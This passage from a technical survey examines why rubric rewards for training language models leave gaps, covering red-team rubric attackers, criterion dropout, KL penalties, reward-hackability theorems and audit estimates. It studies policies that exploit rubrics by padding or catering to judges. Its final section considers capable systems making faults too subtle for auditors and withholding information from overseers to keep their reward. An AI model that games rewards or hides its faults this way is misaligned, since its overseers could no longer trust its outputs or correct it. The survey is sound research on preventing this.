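The attacker may miss gaps that a trained policy would exploit. One model plays the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't detect can pass every step. An attack also counts only if the answer gets full marks, so gaps stay open in any rubric that is too demanding for the attacker to satisfy. A policy can exploit a gap with a much lower score. In the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy padded its answers while meeting only 42.5% of the presence-based criteria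 and 49.6% of the absence-based ones, by weight. The quality judge must also find serious harm, and padding rarely does serious harm in a single answer.

For more than half of the prompts, the process stopped because three rounds in a row produced no accepted revision. The attacks in those rounds may have failed, or the system may have rejected the repairs, so stopping doesn't show that the rubric has no gaps left.

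### An attacker trained on the rubric

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, use a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the attacker. Their rubric generator never changes. It consults a memory of criteria that worked well before, and each criterion earns a score:

$$\text{score} = J(y^*) - \text{mean}_y\, J(y)$$

Here $y^*$ is an expert's reference answer, $y$ ranges over the policy's answers, and $J$ is the judge's mark on that criterion. The main experiments used eight prompts with expert answers and four policy answers to each.

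When the scores stop improving, the researchers train a policy on the current rubrics. They collect its answers, which now satisfy the old criteria, and update the memory by comparing these answers with the references.

OnlineRubrics tends to miss faults that all the policy's answers share, but the reference answer can expose them. If the reference doesn't have such a fault, a criterion against the fault gets the highest possible score of 1.

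In one prompt, a man has had stroke symptoms for five hours because of a blocked large artery. The reference answer recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains why a clot-dissolving drug is less suitable after five hours. The trained attacker wrote a detailed, plausible answer that did not make this comparison clear. The generator then added a criterion for comparing the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

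Policies trained on the final rubrics beat the original model on 60.6% of medical questions, compared with 56.0% without the attacker and 49.6% with the dataset's own rubrics. On summaries of government reports, the attacker made almost no difference (52.9% against 52.6%).

This attacker finds behaviour that training produces, at least for a similar model and amount of training. But even a trivial difference from the reference raises the score. Before the attack, some of the highest-scoring criteria required a single paragraph without Markdown formatting or plain text without LaTeX. The judge that decided the win rates also used the reference as its standard, so part of the improvement could come from imitating the reference's style.

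### Learning from the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) improve rubrics by comparing excellent answers from other models, without using an attacker. They focus on excellent answers because, as they prove, errors near the top of the reward scale do the most harm.

Suppose the starting model's answers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward has the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer with reward $u$, and let a larger $\beta$ mean stronger optimization, as before. The trained policy's expected quality is

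$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{\beta u}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{\beta u}\, du}$$

With $\beta = 10$, the top tenth of the scale carries 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. This fits the earlier example, in which the false claim did the most harm by putting answer C at the top. But the theorem assumes that answers of equal quality get equal rewards. Uncovered faults break that assumption, so the theorem is only a guide here.

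To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers in a pool and adds or revises criteria to tell them apart. The process then repeats. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on health prompts:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
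| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics improved early and then declined quickly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Answers from strong models are unlikely to contain the tricks that a policy learns from a particular rubric, such as messages to the judge. Comparing excellent answers mostly shows what else an answer could include. Only 6.6% of the refinements on health prompts added penalties or prohibitions, and more of these came from the good model's answers than from the better model's. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers used to calculate win rates, so it could have overlooked the same faults both times.

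### Hiding criteria at random

A developer can also make a gap less profitable without finding it. *Rubric Dropout* hides a different random selection of criteria at each training step. If $m_j$ is 1 when criterion $j$ stays and 0 when the method hides it, the reward is

$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is hidden.

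The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to test prompts. Without dropout, the gap between the two judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard widened from 29 to 44 points. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test set | Criteria hidden | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges |
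|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | None | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Hiding about 60% lowered the HealthBench-Hard score to 27.7, slightly worse than hiding nothing. Nearly every result comes from one training run.

Dropout targets policies that cater to the training judge. The gap compares two judges marking the same criteria, so it measures only judge error.

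Any effect of dropout on uncovered failures needs a separate argument, and the paper's mathematics suggests that the effect is weak. If dropout hides each criterion with probability $f$, it multiplies an answer's weighted lead over its group by $1 - f$ on average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Every answer's lead shrinks by the same factor, so an answer with an unlisted fault keeps its average position. Dropout adds the most noise to leads that depend on one criterion and the least to leads spread over many, such as those gained by padding an answer to pick up points across the rubric.

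Dropout may help somewhat against failures that nobody has listed. Late in science training without dropout, every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Answers from policies trained with dropout stayed more varied. The test rubrics also share no criteria with the training rubrics, so the higher test scores with dropout could partly reflect fewer faults of kinds that the training rubrics omitted. Comparing answers without a rubric would test this more directly.

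### A criterion for everything else

A rubric can end with a catch-all criterion such as "The answer contains no other serious error." In principle, this covers every serious fault, so any that is missed counts as a judge error. But the judge has to find the fault without being told what to look for.

Suppose the judge applies a penalty $w$ to a share $d$ of faulty answers and, by mistake, to a share $a$ of sound ones. The penalty then lowers faulty answers by an average of $w(d - a)$ relative to sound ones. In the example with answers A to D, this difference had to exceed 0.2 before training discouraged the false claim. With invented but plausible error rates, the penalty has to exceed these values:

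| Criterion | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers penalized | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the false claim | 95% | 2% | 0.22 |
| "No other serious error" | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |

The catch-all needs more than twice the penalty, and one sound answer in five loses those points by mistake.

Instructions for writing criteria often forbid such broad wording. Zhang and colleagues give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a criterion that is too vague. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties for bad habits that a reward model favours, and requires each penalty to be worded so narrowly that a normal, good answer won't trigger it. Narrow criteria are easier to judge, but they cover only faults that someone has already seen.

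*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a compromise that sorts the criteria for a medical prompt into two to five groups, following the stages of care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group and avoids a broader failure, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to answers for 300 clinical cases. The ordinary rubric reward rose by 0.3 points because no criterion penalized the test, while the new reward fell by 5.8 points.

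The benefit after training was smaller. The table shows scores on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric sum | 26.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 |

Most of the recovery came from grouping, which stops a policy from making up for a missed essential with easy points elsewhere. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The policy still scored far below the untrained model.

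### Adding an overall grade

A developer can also mix the rubric reward with a grade that the judge gives without the rubric:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{free}}$$

Even a perfect grade works only if it makes up a large share of the reward. If $r_{\text{free}}$ equals the true score in the example with answers A to D, the false claim lowers an answer's reward by $0.4\lambda$. Answers with the claim score 0.2 higher on the rubric, so training discourages the claim only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. A share that large could lose much of the rubric's benefit, since grades without a rubric produced a much weaker policy in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

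*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a related test, in which the judge reads the whole rubric but gives one overall grade. In medicine, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.7. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost with the ordinary sum.

The same study shows that an overall opinion can depend heavily on the judge. Two models, neither shown a rubric, compared science answers from the trained and untrained policies. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy's answers in 90.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1.2%. Adding such an opinion to the reward could therefore push the policy in opposite directions, depending on which model is the judge.

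Broad criteria and overall grades cover more faults because they leave more to the judge, so they are only as good as the judge's ability to recognize those faults. Rubrics were supposed to reduce this dependence. Chen and colleagues describe a range of grading methods, from one overall judgement to minimal yes-or-no questions. A catch-all criterion is phrased as a yes-or-no question but still requires an overall judgement. If the judge's overall opinion becomes part of the reward, the policy can also learn to exploit it, and developers then need a different judge for the final check.

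### Holding the policy back

Many training runs subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model. This limits how far the policy can move in any direction, including towards failures that nobody has listed.

The penalty can't tell a useful change from a harmful one. In the idealized policy that Shapira and colleagues analyse, a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. Suppose answers A to D are equally likely at first, with the false claim in C and D. The average true score is then 0.55:

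| Strength of the penalty | Answers with the false claim | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\beta = 1$) | 55% | 0.56 |
| Weak ($\beta = 10$) | 88% | 0.61 |

The strong penalty nearly stops the claim from spreading, but it also prevents most of the improvement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same trade-off in real training. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 restored most of the lost score on the physicians' criteria, but the policy's rubric score and answer length also returned almost to their starting values.

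Early stopping avoids later damage if a developer knows when to stop. In the medical runs of *Rubric Dropout*, the best score from the stronger judge was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria hidden, so stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked nearly as well. But the training reward kept rising after that peak, so only an outside measure could have shown when to stop. The self-internalization gap can provide a stopping signal for judge error, but it probably misses faults that the rubric omits.

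Much of the damage can also happen before an occasional check. In a repeat of the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint, at step 50 of training on the ordinary rubric, and to 23.8 by the end. More than 60% of the loss came before that checkpoint, so a developer would have needed to test the policy earlier, using criteria or judges from outside the training rubric.

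## Can a rubric ever cover every failure?

A rubric can cover every failure in a narrow task whose requirements a program can check, but almost certainly not in open-ended writing. "Every failure" can also mean less than that. A complete rubric could be one that does any of these things:

- It names every possible fault.
- It names every fault that the policy in training will produce.
- It names each fault soon enough after the fault appears.

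A rubric could meet the last of these standards without ever being complete at any one moment.

### Can an incomplete reward be safe?

A rubric wouldn't need to name every fault if the missing ones could do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, comes out in opposite orders:

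$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A policy $\pi$ earns an average rubric reward $J_1(\pi)$ and has an average true quality $J_2(\pi)$. The two rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ but lowers $J_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy can't get worse by scoring higher on the rubric.

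In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are harmless when the omitted details together matter less than any single included one. This works when the included details have equal value, but can fail when they don't. Suppose a rubric for cleaning a house lists the attic, worth 3, and the bedroom, worth 2, but omits the kitchen, worth 1.5. Cleaning only the attic earns 3 and is worth 3, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 2 but is worth 3.5, so the less valuable work scores higher.

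An omission is harmless only if it is worth no more than the smallest gap between two possible scores, and in a detailed rubric these gaps are small. On the bicarbonate rubric, two answers can differ by 1 point out of 22, so if the higher-scoring answer has an unlisted fault worth 2 points, the rubric ranks the worse answer first.

The robot always cleans the same rooms, but a language model's answers vary from sample to sample. This makes safety much harder to achieve, even if the rubric ranks every individual answer correctly:

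| Answer | Rubric score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.5 on the rubric and 0.9 in true quality. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst answer 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both. The second policy scores higher on the rubric, although its answers are worse on average.

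Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are unavoidable if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that training can shift the probabilities slightly in any direction. Two unhackable rewards must then rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, and two weighted sums can agree about every small shift only if they differ only by an added constant and a positive scaling factor.

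The theorem still applies to the set of policies with nearly the best possible reward and to the set of almost deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

The exception is a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward on such a set, there is another reward that is unhackable, isn't constant, and ranks the policies differently. The rankings can differ because the other reward treats two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward.

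*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the proof that a safe imperfect reward exists. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and these lists, treated as points, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only put the policies in one order or its exact reverse, so two rewards cannot partly agree. Even with this correction, the proof shows only that a safe imperfect reward exists. A developer would have to know the true reward to find out whether a particular rubric is one.

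### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Text of limited length fits the theorem's finite setting, but the open-set condition probably doesn't hold for language models. There are far more possible texts than parameters in a network, so training can't adjust every probability independently. Computers also store parameters with limited precision, so the set of policies is, strictly speaking, finite. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every incomplete rubric for a language model is hackable.

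This loophole is not very reassuring, because a single reversed pair is enough to make a rubric hackable. If the rubric-free judges in the strong-judge medical run were right, the trained and untrained models are such a pair.

The definition is also very strict, because it counts tiny reversals and ones that training would never reach. In the three-answer example, a policy that fully optimized the rubric would give the best answer every time. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

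*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a rubric with many gaps can still avoid hacking if training on it raises the true reward overall.

### When listed qualities crowd out the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how an omission becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several qualities, but the reward includes only some of them. All the qualities draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the optimizer can increase one only by reducing another.

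One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. It has four qualities of equal value: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the reward includes only the first two. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and a floor of zero:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
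|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training on an incomplete reward helps at first because the qualities the rubric lists are the scarce ones. After the middle stage, training still increases those qualities, but it reduces others that have become more valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every unlisted quality ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which any fixed, incomplete reward eventually makes the person worse off:

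- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause.
- At least one unlisted quality can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

The example's floor of zero shows why the second condition matters. If all four qualities had started at 2, the true value would have been only 8, and even the final state would have been an improvement.

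The model applies best to a text rubric when answers have a strict length limit, because a sentence written to meet one criterion then leaves less space for everything else. It applies less well to the strong-judge medical run, where answers could grow longer.

Unlike the model, a rubric also has a maximum score. Once every answer meets every criterion, the policy can't raise its score by sacrificing qualities the rubric leaves out. The medical policy was far from that maximum, and training can do a lot of damage before reaching it.

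In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) similarly prove that a model dividing a fixed amount of effort among different qualities puts too little into every quality that the evaluation leaves out. They take it as an axiom that the evaluation leaves some out, so their proof doesn't establish that gaps are inevitable.

They then argue that coverage gets worse for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each tool can fail on its own or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who writes five criteria per tool could cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050.

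This count may make the problem look larger than it is, because a broad criterion such as "does not delete files without permission" covers many combinations. Some combinations also matter much more than others.

### Why rubrics have gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts, which rarely specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for many of the same reasons. The right-hand column applies some of these reasons to rubrics:

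| Why a contract has a gap | A similar gap in a rubric |
|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the situation | The policy starts to switch languages in the middle of an answer |
| Drafting the term would cost too much | A physician stops after 30 criteria |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | The judge can't look up whether a source exists |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The developer plans to revise the rubric during training |
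| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The developer relies on a judge's overall grade |

Some gaps in a rubric are deliberate. A developer who knows little about how the policy will fail may do better to wait for its answers before writing criteria than to guess at the failures.

Filling only some of the gaps can also make a rubric worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic result about teachers, who are expected to raise test scores and encourage creative problem-solving. Paying them by test scores can lead them to put less effort into teaching creativity, so a fixed salary may work better. A rubric can have the same problem, as in the earlier example of caveats and padding.

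Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but can't easily list every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

A rubric is hard to make complete mostly because an answer can add statements beyond the required facts. A criterion that requires a dose of about 150 mEq rules out every wrong dose without listing them. But the answer can also make any number of other statements, and no list of required facts will catch the false ones.

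### Where full coverage is possible

A rubric for a program that sorts numbers can catch every incorrect output with two criteria. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers that went in. With only the first criterion, a program that returned an empty list would pass.

This specification completely covers the output but not everything the user cares about. A program could sort the numbers correctly and also delete the user's files. More generally, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward for a narrow task is hackable when it stands in for people's broader values.

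Restricting the form of an answer is another way to close gaps. If the policy may reply only with a number and a unit, it can't invent a medical guideline, but the restriction also prevents it from warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

A catch-all criterion such as "no other serious error" makes a rubric complete in theory, but the judge still has to find the errors. Rezaei and colleagues note that such generic criteria work especially poorly for faults specific to one prompt.

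Contracts also rely on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom imply a term against causing damage. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock the vase over because its reward includes no such term.

Writing the rule down wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because breaking the vase may be the right choice if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on social norms from outside the reward. With a catch-all criterion, the judge has to supply those norms.

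*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tries to recover qualities missing from a rubric without naming them. Its method starts from an overall preference signal and uses a statistical technique called Cholesky whitening to extract what the rubric's dimensions don't cover. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than training on a single reward or simply combining several. But the method can recover only faults that affect the overall preference. It may also recover little of a fault that always rises and falls with the listed scores, as padding might with a completeness score.

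If a single overall score equalled true quality, maximizing it would produce the best allocation of effort, even in Wang and Huang's model. They therefore go too far when they object to relying on one score because it compresses many qualities into a single number. The difficulty is finding a judge whose score responds correctly to every fault.

### How many faults has an audit missed?

A rubric for one policy only has to cover the faults that policy produces, not every possible fault. Nobody can count the faults an audit has missed, but a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can estimate how often they occur.

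Suppose auditors read 2,000 rollouts and sort the faults into types. They see three of these types exactly once, each in a different rollout. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next rollout shows a new type is

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{rollouts}} = \frac{3}{2000} = 0.15\%$$

Only three of the 2,000 rollouts contain a failure type that is absent from the other 1,999, so a rollout picked at random has a 3 in 2,000 chance of containing such a type. The next rollout should be about as likely to contain a failure type that none of the 2,000 contain.

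In a batch of 512 rollouts, the expected number with a new type of failure is about 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 54%. Even after a thorough audit, about half of all training batches may therefore contain unlisted failures.

This estimate is rough because it is based on a count of only three. If we assume a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, the 95% range is about 0.03% to 0.44%, or 0.2 to 2.2 rollouts per batch.

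A strict guarantee is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem about the gap between the estimate and the true probability. For $N$ independent samples, the gap is, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

With 2,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, this comes to 11.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.15 points would take about 11 million rollouts.

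Software testers can collect samples on that scale because computers generate and run the tests. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to automated testing. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would lead to a discovery fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. Some risk remains even if the tests have never made the program crash.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one type, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) explains for machine-learning systems in general. If an audit finds 40 different false claims, counting them all as one type adds nothing to the number of types seen once. Counting each claim as a separate type adds 40 to that number and raises the estimate by two percentage points. For a rubric, it makes sense to count two faults as one type if one criterion would cover both.

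### Why the estimate expires

The calculation assumes that the next rollout comes from the same policy as the audited ones, but training changes the policy. A fault that occurs in one answer in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in the audit. If it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, training can eventually make it common, so an audit done before training is weak evidence of how the policy will behave later.

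The prompts have to stay the same too, and the samples should be independent. Sixteen rollouts for each of 125 prompts also make 2,000, but a fault caused by one unusual prompt might appear 16 times. It would count as a familiar type in the audit, although another unusual prompt could easily cause a new type of fault. One rollout from each of 2,000 prompts would avoid this problem.

The estimate also covers only faults that the auditors can recognize. If every answer contains a subtle error that they accept as true, the result is still 0.15%.

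New types of failure may become rarer as more failures are sampled. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one fixed field of use, the number of recurring failure types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures sampled. If growth follows that limit, going from 1,000 failures to 10,000 reveals only as many new types as going from 100 to 1,000. But the paper treats this as an empirical assumption and does not prove it, and since a logarithm grows without bound, new types could keep appearing even if the assumption holds.

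### Can correction replace foresight?

A developer may not need to predict a rubric's faults if someone can correct them as they appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this idea with a second version of their model, in which the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then change the reward or switch the system off.

Checking isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the system destroys an unlisted quality for a negligible gain in a listed one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces unlisted qualities only as much as it must to improve the listed ones.

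At each check, the person lists the qualities that currently matter most relative to their cost. The model calls this ratio a quality's sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount of quality $i$, $U$ is true value and $C$ is the use of the shared resource. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the reward includes the right two qualities. At the middle stage all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop or change the list.

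Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value keeps rising under this scheme, provided that the system doesn't move too far between checks. The guarantee holds until an unlisted quality matters as much as the listed ones. In the example, this happens at the best possible state, even though the reward never listed more than two of the four qualities at once.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a different guarantee for its own correction method, which is that the best policy under the repaired reward is no worse than a reference policy. This sets a useful minimum, but the best policy can still have serious faults if its strengths make up for them.

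Rubric training doesn't fully meet the efficiency assumption. Policies can drift in ways that earn no reward, as they did in the coin-flip experiment. Someone also has to notice each fault and fix it in time.

### Recognizing a fault and fixing it in time

A fault is often much easier to recognize than to predict, as with the language switch in OnlineRubrics and the stray Python code in DR Tulu's survey-paper experiment.

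A gradual decline is harder to see, especially if the scores a developer watches keep rising, as they did in the strong-judge medical run. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model avoids this problem because they see every quality, including those the reward omits, and know how much each one matters.

The correction also has to arrive while some answers still lack the fault, because GRPO can learn only from differences within a group. The table assumes that answers are independent and groups contain 16:

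| Answers with the fault | Groups with at least one clean answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

If 99% of answers have the fault, adding a criterion against it has no effect in most groups. The biases planted in CHERRL spread within tens of steps, so a monthly review of the rubric would be far too slow for a run that lasts a few days.

A developer who discovers a fault late can still return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with the new criterion. The success of the frozen final rubric from *AMARIS* suggests that this is practical. Retraining takes computing time, however, and it can't undo any harm the model caused after release.

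### When the policy is more capable than its overseers

Most of the experiments on correcting rubrics used overseers stronger than the policy, such as o3-mini in OnlineRubrics and GPT-5.1 in AMARIS. A company that trains the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as the overseer.

An overseer who can't follow an answer may fail to recognize its faults even after seeing them many times. Those faults then go uncorrected, and the audit results can improve although the policy is no better. In the Good–Turing example, if the policy learns to make two of the three rare faults too subtle for the auditors to notice, the estimate falls from 0.15% to 0.05%.

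Wang and Huang suggest that this could happen without any intent to deceive, because more capable systems produce longer and more complex work that is harder to check. They conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. Beyond that level, more capability could leave people worse off. Their argument for the conjecture is incomplete.

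Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a system that expects people to change its reward. It might withhold information from them to keep its current reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy has to rule this out, because it works only if the system doesn't interfere with the person's ability to update the reward.

Outside checks, such as running code or searching for a cited guideline, still work no matter how capable the policy is. But someone has to think to run them, and they can't detect padding.
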